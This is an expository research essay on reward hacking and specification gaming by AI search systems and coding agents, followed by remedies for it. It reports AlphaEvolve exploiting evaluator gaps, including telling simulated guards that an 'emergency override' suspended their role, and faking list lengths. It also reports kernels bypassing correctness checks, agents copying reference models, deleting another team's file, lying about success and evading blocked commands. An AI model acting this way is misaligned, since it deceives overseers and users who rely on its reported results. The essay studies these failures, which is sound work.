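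*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several. One problem was to mark as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 points and spent months looking for 112, which AlphaEvolve found. A computer can check all 227,920 triples of those points, which would expose any exploit.

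For most problems, each evolving program was a search procedure with a time budget, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One call to the language model could therefore start a numerical search through millions of candidates. This puts far more selection pressure on the evaluator than one would expect from the number of model calls, and the numerical search can run into a flaw in the evaluator without any help from the model.

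### Checks with gaps in them

Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in several set-ups. Some of their evaluators tested a requirement only at separate points, although it had to hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator might test whether a function is never negative between 0 and 1 by checking 101 evenly spaced points. The function cos(200πx) − 0.5 would pass because it equals 0.5 at every one of them, but it is negative over two thirds of the interval. Checking 1,001 points would catch that function but miss cos(2,000πx) − 0.5. Few people would write such a function by accident, but rewarding a numerical search for lowering the function's average pushes it toward functions like these.

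An evaluator is safer if it gives credit only for what can be proven. One of the 67 problems is to find the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator removed every part of the solid that would leave the corridor along the way. If the evaluator had checked only a few positions, the solid could have cut through a wall between them. To prevent this, Georgiev and colleagues moved the solid in very small steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, which is less than 2 percent below their best estimate of 1.84 and larger than the volumes of two earlier designs, about 1.74 and 1.77.

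Researchers who make a score easier to search can also make it a worse measure of the goal. Like Thompson's circuit, AlphaEvolve often needed credit for small improvements. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a score that measured the distances between them worked better than one that counted the touching pairs. But such a score can also reward near misses, which can be worthless in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One considered giving partial credit for constructions that nearly met a condition, but pointed out that a 99 percent solution to this problem is very different from a complete one. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for every miss, which keeps the score smooth but gives incomplete answers low scores.

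### Programs that talk to a cheap model

In two further experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolving programs call language models themselves. The first was a guessing game. A program earned 1,000 units for each hidden mathematical function it identified, and the game ended after five wrong guesses. The program could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that was given the function and told never to reveal it. It could also spend 10 units to consult a model that wasn't given the function.

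At first the programs played as intended, asking whether the function was periodic or a polynomial and then having the second model write code to find a function that fitted the answers. But scoring one program took hundreds of oracle calls, so the researchers had to use a very cheap model as the oracle. Some phrasings led it to repeat the formula in its reply, for example by explaining whether 1/(x+6) is periodic. Eventually, the programs that extracted the formula fastest scored highest.

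The researchers then allowed the oracle to answer only "yes" or "no", and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, since one word can't contain a formula, but the programs now depended on the oracle being right, and it was often wrong, especially on harder questions. If a program relies on ten answers, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being correct, all ten will be correct only about 35 percent of the time. Counting other replies as "yes" probably added more errors, because it turned confused replies into definite answers. The repaired programs still beat programs that had no access to language models, but they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

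The second experiment used a logic puzzle. Three guards stand before doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about what is behind the first door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

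Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow the rules. It uses questions of the form "If I asked you whether this is so, would you say yes?" But it scored only $83 because the cheap models were confused by the double question. Simpler wording raised this to $94. In its notes, the model then proposed attacking the simulation instead of solving the puzzle. Later programs told the guard that an emergency override had suspended its role and that it must answer truthfully. The last of these scored the full $110.

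Rewording the question was legitimate, because the clearer version would still win against guards that follow the rules. The override is an exploit, since a proper liar would ignore it and lie. The evaluator had thus ranked a correct solution below a wrong one. (The next section considers what notes like these show about intent.)

### What AlphaEvolve's users found

Exploits also appeared outside the researchers' experiments with cheap models. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments but give no count. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new list type and changed what its length meant.

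A candidate program can falsify its own measurements even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator. Python's `len()` function gets an object's length by calling the object's own `__len__` method. If the candidate program supplies an object whose method always returns 1,000, an evaluator that uses `len()` will record 1,000 regardless of the object's contents. Protecting the evaluator's code therefore isn't enough if the evaluator relies on the candidate's code to measure the result.

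*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026), one of the papers that came out of this access to AlphaEvolve, concerns a procedure that removes the sharp points of a geometric shape step by step. To prove that such a procedure ends, mathematicians look for a ranking function, whose value is computed from the current shape and keeps falling as the procedure runs. In early runs, some ranking functions used signals that revealed how far the procedure had progressed, such as the number of certain components it had created. A function that only counts down at each step always falls, but it gives no information about the shape.

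Bérczi responded by requiring that the same input always give the same output. This rules out hidden memory and random numbers, but it still allows a counter that is part of the input. Later ranking functions still received measures of those components, and one part of the final function falls as their total grows. This may be legitimate, since established algorithms for simpler cases also use such data, but the score alone can't show whether it is.

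### Gaming or poor generalization

Bérczi's later runs had a different problem: AlphaEvolve produced a ranking function that worked on all 71 test shapes, but GPT-5.2 Pro found a shape outside the test set on which it failed. Bérczi added this and other hard cases to make a set of 100, and about four hours later AlphaEvolve had a function that worked on all of them. That this function works beyond the 100 is a conjecture.

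Georgiev and colleagues describe a similar case involving a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n-by-n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3. The prompt specified a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square. One of these programs did well on some other sizes and poorly on the rest.

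These programs earned their scores by doing what the evaluator measured. The earlier test for an exploit, rescoring the candidate with a repaired evaluator, can be extended to separate such cases from gaming by also scoring the candidate on new cases. The candidate gamed the evaluator if its score drops under a more accurate check of the same output or on new cases of the same kind. If the score drops only on a different kind of case, the candidate generalized poorly.

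| Candidate | Change that lowers its score | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Function that is negative between checkpoints | Exact check of the same function | Gaming |
| Guessing program that obtains the formula | Oracle that doesn't leak | Gaming |
| Override message to the guards | Guards that follow the rules | Gaming |
| List with a false length | Independent count of its items | Gaming |
| Compiler that looks up stored answers | New test programs of the same kind | Gaming |
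| Tiling program | Grid sizes that are not perfect squares | Poor generalization |
| Ranking function for 71 shapes | Shapes unlike those in the set | Poor generalization |

The boundary between gaming and poor generalization depends on what counts as the same kind of case and on what the user wants. The Olympiad asked only about n = 2,025, which is 45 squared, so the tiling program answers that question perfectly with 2,112 tiles. For someone who needs every grid size, the program satisfies the stated measure but misses its purpose, which is specification gaming in the broad sense used so far. The function that mishandled decimals is also gaming in this sense. The narrower distinction still helps in choosing a repair, because gaming usually calls for a better measurement, while poor generalization usually calls for more varied cases.

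### The AI CUDA Engineer

The Tokyo company Sakana AI applied a similar loop to GPU kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) describes the system. Language models translated operations from PyTorch, a standard software library, into kernels. An evaluator timed each kernel and compared its output with PyTorch's. The models then read up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and wrote new ones. The system also archived successful kernels and used them as examples for other tasks, so an exploit that passed the check could spread between tasks.

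Lange and colleagues reported speedups of up to 381 times over PyTorch, with a median of 1.34 over all 250 tasks. Outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the large speedups, and Sakana AI acknowledged a problem within four days of the report's publication. The company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels.

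Such an exploit can be very simple. Suppose an evaluator computes the right answer, releases the memory that holds it, and then gives the kernel the same memory for its own output. A kernel that does nothing leaves the right answer in place and passes. It is faster than any kernel that does the work, so a search that ranks kernels by speed will rank it first if it is generated. A few such kernels could account for the record speedups while barely changing the median speedup.

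The benchmark, KernelBench, still had exploitable flaws after the memory bug was fixed. In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran an improved version of the system on 200 of its tasks (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. If they removed a fifth of the tasks, the average speedup on those tasks must have been about 9.7 times. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

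The flaws were in the tasks. Some had correct outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could exceed them, so a kernel that returned only zeros might pass. Others gave almost the same output for every random input, which let a kernel ignore the input. Others included operations that made no difference to the result. Lange and colleagues count skipping these operations as an exploit, but a good compiler would also skip an operation that can never matter. Skipping one is gaming only if it would matter for other inputs or network weights.

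The replacement benchmark tests each kernel under several settings, where speedups reached about 2.5x, but the search timed kernels at only one input size. Some of the simpler kernels lost part of their advantage at other sizes, while a more complex one kept it. This is again poor generalization, since the speedup at the timed size was real.

### Later kernel and research agents

Other researchers have since had to filter Sakana AI's published kernels before using them. For *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), reviewers started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If it gamed the test or only called PyTorch's own routines, they rejected it and moved to the next fastest. Checking the fastest kernels first makes sense because a search for speed tends to put exploits among them.

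*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from Weco AI, measured how often a kernel's speedup carries over to real use. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each optimized 43 kernels. The search measured only each kernel's speed in isolation, and the researchers then tested the kernel in a full training run. In 73.8 percent of cases, the kernel was faster in isolation but the training run was no faster or failed.

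Not all of these were exploits. A kernel that turns off gradient calculation runs faster and makes training impossible, which is clearly gaming. But if an operation takes up 1 percent of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 0.5 percent. Measurement noise can easily hide a gain that small, so the researchers would count a real improvement as a hack.

The problem grew with more search, from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The paper describes these figures in one place as the share of hacked tasks and in another as the difference between two success rates. The final figure doesn't match the 70 to 84 percent the paper reports for the three models in the standard set-up. The size of the increase is therefore less certain than its direction.

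Similar behaviour occurs when agents do research tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a model that was asked to make a training script run faster. The model copied the finished reference model instead of training one. The experimenter suspected a misunderstanding and added a sentence to the prompt saying that copying was not allowed, but the model still did it, so unclear wording is an unlikely explanation.

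### SpecBench

People found many of these kernel exploits only by running the program under conditions the search had never used. SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI released in May 2026, includes this kind of check in 30 larger programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature, while the held-out tests combine these features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires the combinations to work, so the held-out tests add no new requirements.

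Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

One database passed 100 percent of the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good program, because a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero.

A coding agent wrote the programs, and a search strategy determined which version the agent worked on next. Zhao and colleagues compared three strategies. AIDE keeps a tree of versions and branches from the most promising one. Linear always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch also works along a single line but keeps the best version so far.

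Weco AI develops AIDE, and three of SpecBench's four authors also worked on the AIDE paper. The results don't obviously favour AIDE. It had the best held-out results with Codex, but it had the largest gap with OpenCode and selected the compiler with stored answers over a real one. With Claude Code, all three strategies had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

The gap was larger on bigger tasks. Zhao and colleagues report in one place that it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the researchers' reference solution, and in another place by 27. This growth is in the 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, so it shows how fast the bad cases get worse rather than the typical ones. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

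The benchmark's own design may account for part of this growth, because the bigger tasks don't have more visible tests:

| Size of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

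Large tasks give an agent about a ninth as many visible tests per line as small ones. Larger programs also have more features that can interact, and this design can't separate the two causes. Real projects may well have the same problem, but a team that writes more tests as its program grows might see a smaller increase. Some of the gaps are also imprecise because the test sets are small. One large database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points.

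### What more search steps did

Zhao and colleagues measured the gap after every search step and found that it didn't close as the agent kept working, which suggests that it isn't only a sign of unfinished work. With Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in later steps. OpenCode's was the largest for most of the run. In the worst tenth of runs, large gaps lasted throughout and often widened. The typical gap rose under AIDE and Linear and stayed flatter under Autoresearch, but it never disappeared.

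The widening gap shows that the visible score became a less reliable guide as the search went on. By then most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so these scores could hardly distinguish good programs from bad ones. The gap can widen even when the software improves. If the visible score rises from 60 to 95 percent and the held-out score from 50 to 70, the program is much better, but the gap grows from 10 to 25 points. To establish overoptimization, the held-out score itself would have to fall.

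### Inability or gaming

A program can also fail the held-out tests because the agent couldn't write a better one. Zhao and colleagues argue that a positive gap reflects gaming, since the held-out tests require nothing new. That follows only if the agent could meet the requirements. Suppose an agent works on each feature until its visible test passes, so the program passes all the visible tests, but in other situations each feature works 90 percent of the time, independently of the rest. A held-out test combining three features then passes 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and one combining five passes 59 percent of the time. The gap is 27 or 41 points, although the agent's work was ordinary and imperfect.

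One of Zhao and colleagues' own experiments supports this objection. They tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had used a different set of tests, so neither they nor the model could have gamed SpecBench's. Yet the compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and only 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from faulty programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one with a break statement outside any loop. The tests used in its development had contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but by the distinction above it is poor generalization. On the same task, the agents that searched with AIDE had a median gap of 55 points. The extra 40 points can't all be attributed to gaming, because those agents also had far less time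 and help.

Adding tests is a more direct way to separate the two explanations. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9. The agent could evidently do much of the missing work, but doing it would not have raised its score before. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, which suggests that the agent couldn't do the work. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. An agent that can't meet the harder tests properly may try to pass them individually, so inability can itself lead to gaming.

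The search selected the compiler with stored answers over a better program, so inability can't explain the result. Recognising a case like this requires looking at the code or the search history as well as the gap. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives coding agents the chance to tamper with their tests, found explicit reward hacking by both Codex and Claude Code. According to Zhao and colleagues, it also found that language-model judges detected the hacking better than held-out tests did.

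## Blind selection and deliberate cheating

A compiler that passes its tests by looking up stored answers is an example of specification gaming, whichever of three processes produced it. The generator may have produced the exploit by chance, and the search kept it because it scored well. The model may have learned to produce such exploits earlier, in training on scored tasks. Or the model may have worked out during the task how the evaluator operates and tailored its output to it.

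GenProg changes code blindly, so its exploits arise purely by chance. With a language model, an exploit can have more than one source, because models learn in training to reason about evaluators, and a search can multiply an exploit whatever its origin. Separating the sources requires finding out whether the exploit would go away with a change in the selection, in the model's training or in what the model knows about the scoring.

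### Experiments that would tell them apart

The simplest measurement compares how often single drafts contain the exploit with how often the search returns it. If 70 percent of single drafts contain it, selection explains little of the rate after the search. If only one draft in 1,000 contains it, choosing the best of 100 single drafts would return it at most a tenth of the time. A loop that returned it half the time after 100 evaluations must therefore have made the exploit more likely during the search.

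Researchers could rerun the task with the tests and scores hidden from the generator while the evaluator still records a score. Chance errors should be about as common as before, and exploits that depend on reasoning about the evaluator should mostly disappear. The effect on habits is harder to predict, because a habit of writing code for particular test inputs only appears when the tests are visible. Giving the model a false description of the evaluator could separate habit from reasoning. A model that reasons about the scoring would try to exploit the evaluator as described, while a model acting from habit would use the same exploit even if the description implied it wouldn't work.

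| Change to the experiment | Exploits from chance | Exploits from habit | Exploits from reasoning about the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count single drafts, without selection | Usually rare | Often common | Often common |
| Hide the tests and scores from the generator | Rate about the same | Rate falls if tests set off the habit | Rate falls sharply |
| Describe the evaluator falsely | Rate about the same | Rate about the same | Exploits fit the false description |
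| Use a version of the model from before its training on scored tasks | Rate changes only as the model's errors do | Rate falls | Rate may fall, since training also teaches such reasoning |

The agents that Vaid tested rarely cheated when working alone. When they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the shared record was still empty. The tests were equally faulty in both cases and no search chose among the agents, so neither selection nor chance errors can explain so large a difference. It could still come from a habit that the word "accepted" triggers or from reasoning about what the evaluator wants.

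All of these experiments need a reliable count of exploits, but human readers and language-model judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids these mistakes by planting detectable exploits in a benchmark of command-line and coding tasks, so that a program can count each use. The prompts also vary in how much they reveal about the planted exploit, which changes what the model knows about the evaluator. However, the count covers only planted flaws, so a model that exploits a different one would look honest.

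### The argument from selection alone

The claim that selection can produce gaming from a model with no wish to cheat rests on four premises:

1. The generator's drafts vary, and a few of them contain something that the evaluator overrates.
2. The evaluator scores those drafts above honest ones.
3. The search returns a draft because of its score and for no other reason.
4. The search draws enough drafts for at least one of the few to turn up.

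If all four premises hold, the search will return exploits far more often than single drafts contain them. None of the premises depends on what the generator is trying to do, so the conclusion applies both to random mutation and to a model that is sincerely trying to do the task but sometimes makes a mistake that looks right to the evaluator.

The first premise is well supported for simple exploits. Zhou's small model wrote many broken programs that its judge accepted as working, and an ordinary oversight was enough to produce the function that mishandled decimals. The premise is much weaker for exploits with many steps. If an exploit requires five unusual actions, and the model takes each one in twenty times, the exploit appears in one attempt in 3.2 million.

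Rogero describes a case of this kind from Anthropic. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failed attempts. Identifying the benchmark and downloading an encoded file earn no points, so selection by score could not have built up this sequence of steps during the task, and eighteen independent attempts at the same elaborate plan are far too many to be chance.

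The second premise fails surprisingly often. On a pass-or-fail test, an exploit that passes scores the same as honest work that passes. Suppose 40 percent of attempts are honest successes and 0.8 percent are exploits that pass. If the search picks at random among the passing attempts, it returns an exploit about 2 percent of the time, however many attempts it makes. That rate keeps growing with more attempts only if the evaluator scores the exploit above honest work, as a speed test does when a kernel does no work.

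The third premise is true of best-of-n sampling by definition, but not of the essay loop, which kept every revision. Yet nobody would say that GPT-3.5 was trying to deceive its judge, so feedback can produce gaming without selection or intent.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how large the search is and how rare the exploit is. It easily holds for a numerical search inside an AlphaEvolve program, which may try millions of candidates, but not for a user who draws eight drafts if the exploit occurs in one draft in 1,000.

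The argument is sound wherever its premises hold, and the experiments with random mutation prove that they sometimes all do. Gaming therefore doesn't require a wish to cheat, but this isn't evidence about what led to a particular exploit by a 2026 model.

### How often single runs cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, provides a baseline for how often current models cheat when nobody selects among their runs. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The highest rate among the 20 models was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

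Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed and finished without filing a report.

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent must come from the models themselves or from the software that ran them. Selection among runs played no part. (An agent can try several approaches within one run and keep what works, so a run isn't quite a single draft.)

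A low exploit rate can still matter under heavy search. If each draft had an independent 0.8 percent chance of containing an exploit, and the evaluator always ranked exploits highest, best-of-100 would return one 55 percent of the time (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), a 69-fold increase. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, no search could raise the rate by a factor of more than 1.6, because the rate is already so high.

The 55 percent figure is an illustration, not a forecast, mainly because 0.8 percent is an average over scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8 percent. Best-of-100 would then return an exploit nearly every time in that scenario and never elsewhere, or 4 percent of the time overall. The 55 percent figure assumes the same risk in every scenario, which gives the highest overall rate possible for that average if the runs within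 each scenario are independent.

An exploit may also score no higher than a legitimate solution. If the evaluator measured only free space in the cache, an agent that deleted another team's file would score the same as one that deleted an equal amount of junk. If the drafts share a record, one cheat can prompt others, as it did among Vaid's agents, so the runs are no longer independent.

Sampling error also matters because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.1 percent, and Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. For that range, under the same simple assumptions, best-of-10 would return an exploit between 11 and 56 percent of the time.

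No single cheating rate applies to a model across all tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity exercises and found that 37.1 percent of the passes under the basic prompt involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Earlier audits of Cybench, a benchmark of similar exercises, found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. According to Rogero, the research organisation Transluce found that nearly 2 percent of ordinary coding sessions contained severe cases of agents lying about their success or weakening the checks on their work. These figures have different denominators and count different acts, so none of them can be taken as the rate on a new task.

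### The case that training is to blame

The rival explanation is that recent gaming comes mainly from reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. If a model cheats successfully during training, it becomes more likely to cheat again. Rogero calls this "almost tautologically true". On this view, a search at most reveals a tendency to cheat that the model already has.

A comparison that Rogero reproduces from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) supports it. METR gave the same task with different additions to the prompt and counted how often the model gamed it:

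| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The exploit rate was 80 percent before any selection, so search isn't needed to explain the exploits. The requests also made little difference, which fits a strong habit. The rise from 80 to 95 percent doesn't establish that asking for the intended method makes cheating worse. All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests 20 attempts per prompt, and in that case the rise is only three attempts.

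More recent models respond more to instructions. In Kouremetis's study, prompts against cheating cut the average cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. This is evidence against the chance explanation, since telling a model not to cheat shouldn't make its accidental errors about four times rarer. Four models cheated more under such prompts, but some of those increases could easily be noise, because each model had only 23 runs per prompt (1,518 runs across 22 models, 23 tasks and three prompts).

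None of this shows that reinforcement learning caused the cheating. Rogero reports that Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found higher rates of reward hacking in models given reinforcement learning after their initial training. This is only an association, since models that differ in this training usually differ in other ways too. An experiment by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research is more informative because it followed one model, o3, through training. The researchers trained beliefs into the model about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then tested whose preferences it followed when these preferences conflicted. It favoured the grader, increasingly so as o3's training went on. This comes close to the false-description test, and it suggests that training strengthened reasoning about the evaluator, not just a fixed set of tricks.

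Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically teach models to hack rewards, however. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reward hacking was harder to elicit through reinforcement learning than expected. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they were training tend not to generalise reward hacking from one coding problem to another. When they trained models on examples instead, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily. Other kinds of training can also teach a model to exploit a poor measure. Rogero cites medical models that learned to detect pneumonia from labelled scans and relied partly on which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases.

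Blind selection and deliberate cheating overlap as explanations, because reinforcement learning is itself a form of selection. A model tries many outputs, and training reinforces whatever scored well, including exploits that first arose by accident. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the selection took place in training or during the search. An exploit selected in training shows up in single drafts, while one selected during the search rarely does. By that standard, training better explains METR's 80 percent figure and probably the Gemini 3.8 Flash results, while search better explains Zhou's programs and rare flaws in large runs.

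### Whether the model knows it is cheating

AlphaEvolve's notes on the puzzle of the three guards are a different kind of evidence, because the proposal to attack the simulation came before the programs that attacked it. Random mutation doesn't involve such proposals, so chance followed by selection doesn't explain well how the exploit began, though selection did keep the versions that worked. A further test would be to delete the note, let the model continue from the same point many times, and see whether the attack still appears. If it appeared just as often, the note would have described the exploit without causing it.

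An exploit is fully deliberate only if the model recognises that the output misses the purpose of the task and produces it anyway for the score. Even a note that caused the exploit wouldn't prove that the model recognised this. METR argues that models in 2025 met this description, because they showed awareness that users didn't want the behaviour and disavowed cheating when asked. That shows the models had this knowledge, but not that they used it while working on the task.

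Written reasoning can fill some of this gap. In one excerpt that Rogero quotes, an OpenAI model in training wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true," which is hard to read as an accident. Thaman found an explicit rationale in the written reasoning of 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes, but adds that models often seem to present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such a model is reasoning about the evaluator but may not regard its solution as cheating. In the other 28 percent, we can't tell from the written reasoning whether the model cheated deliberately, because it may have left out its reasons or had none.

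How a system responds when someone closes a loophole might also be a sign of intent. When the Qwen team at Alibaba blocked certain GitHub commands, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. Under Kouremetis's prompts, cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Blind search also finds new workarounds, as it did with Krcah's jumping creatures and Ofria's programs, but only after another round of evolution. An agent that finds a workaround within a single run has no population and few trials to learn from, so it more likely found it by reasoning.

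### Whether more capable models cheat more

Studies have found both less and more gaming in better models. Gaming should decrease as models improve if it comes only from mistakes that an evaluator overlooks, but it might increase if it depends on understanding the evaluator.

| Study | What it measured | Could honest work succeed? | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' essay study | Judge's marks above human readers' marks | Yes | Gap closed for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5 |
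| SpecBench | Visible tests passed minus held-out tests passed | Yes | Smaller gaps |
| ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the task | No | More cheating, except among Claude models |
| Cursor's audit | Finding a known solution instead of deriving one | Yes | More cheating in general, except among GPT models |

The essay study compared only two models, which is too few to show a trend. SpecBench has more, and Zhao and colleagues found that the gap shrank as scores rose on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This is weaker evidence about cheating than it seems, because nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests. The gap was therefore close to 100 percent minus the held-out score, so a smaller gap mostly meant that a model wrote better software.

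ImpossibleBench has the opposite bias, because a model that is better at getting around the tests will cheat more often, while being better at the real task doesn't help a model pass. Cursor's audit is closer to ordinary work, but its 63 percent figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is a share of successful solutions. A model that is better at searching the web will find more published fixes even if it is no more inclined to look for them.

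The exceptions, Claude in one study and GPT in the other, suggest that how a developer trains its models matters at least as much as how capable they are. Gray Swan's results suggest the same. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent, all far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But newer models evidently don't always cheat less. Only months earlier, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on its software tasks in the same set-up.

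Rogero is more confident that exploits are becoming more sophisticated, with more steps and planning. This can happen even if models cheat less often. A model that solves most tasks honestly has less reason to cheat, but its exploits can still be more elaborate when it does.

The studies may disagree partly because a task's difficulty affects whether a model games it. In Thaman's benchmark, some models that didn't game the standard tasks began to do so on harder versions. On a fixed set of tasks, the strongest model may look honest only because it seldom gets stuck. A fairer comparison would use tasks matched to each model's ability, so that honest attempts succeed equally often for every model.

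## Ways to limit the gaming

A user who can't retrain the generator can still select less aggressively, penalize unfamiliar outputs, fix the evaluator, or check the selected outputs with a test the search can't influence. Each remedy assumes something about the flaw. Selecting less aggressively, for example, helps against an exploit that appears in one draft in a thousand, but hardly at all against one that appears in most drafts.

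### Selecting less hard

Drawing fewer drafts is the simplest way to reduce selection pressure. *Soft best-of-n sampling*, which Khalaf and colleagues tested, instead keeps all n drafts but picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every draft is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. If four drafts score 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then at λ = 5 the rule picks the top draft 65 percent of the time and the next one 24 percent. An exploit that scores just above a good draft is then only slightly more likely to be picked than that draft, whereas best-of-n would always choose the exploit over it. In summarizing a Reddit post, soft best-of-n did about 10 percent better than best-of-n.

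Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which has one setting, μ, instead of soft best-of-n's two, n and λ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many drafts. For any average percentile of the winner, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum. But best-of-4 is already within about 0.02 nats of the minimum, so the improvement is small. The practical advantage is that μ can be any positive number, not just a whole number like n. Best-of-Poisson still overoptimizes if μ is too high.

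Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune chooses the setting for any of these rules, such as n in best-of-n. It needs a sample of drafts with both proxy scores and true-quality labels. It converts the scores to percentiles, calculates how average true quality changes as the setting rises, and returns the setting at which that change is zero. In best-of-n, raising n makes outputs above percentile e^(−1/n) more common and the rest less common. At n = 17 this threshold is the 94th percentile, so more drafts help only if the outputs above it are better on average than those they displace. In soft best-of-n, average true quality peaks when proxy score and true quality are no longer correlated among the returned outputs.

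HedgeTune's weak point is its labels, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest a stronger judge could supply, but the chosen setting would reflect that judge's flaws. The labelled sample must also include the rare exploits. In the one-in-100 example, a user needs about 300 labelled drafts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the sample contains none, quality will appear to keep rising with n, and HedgeTune will recommend the largest n available. HedgeTune also assumes that quality has a single turning point, which the theorem about the hacking threshold guarantees only under an extra condition.

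Huang and colleagues instead limit how much likelier a search can make any output, however many drafts it draws. Their selection rule works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of drafts and score them.
2. Compute a cutoff from the scores and a setting, β. A smaller β gives a higher cutoff.
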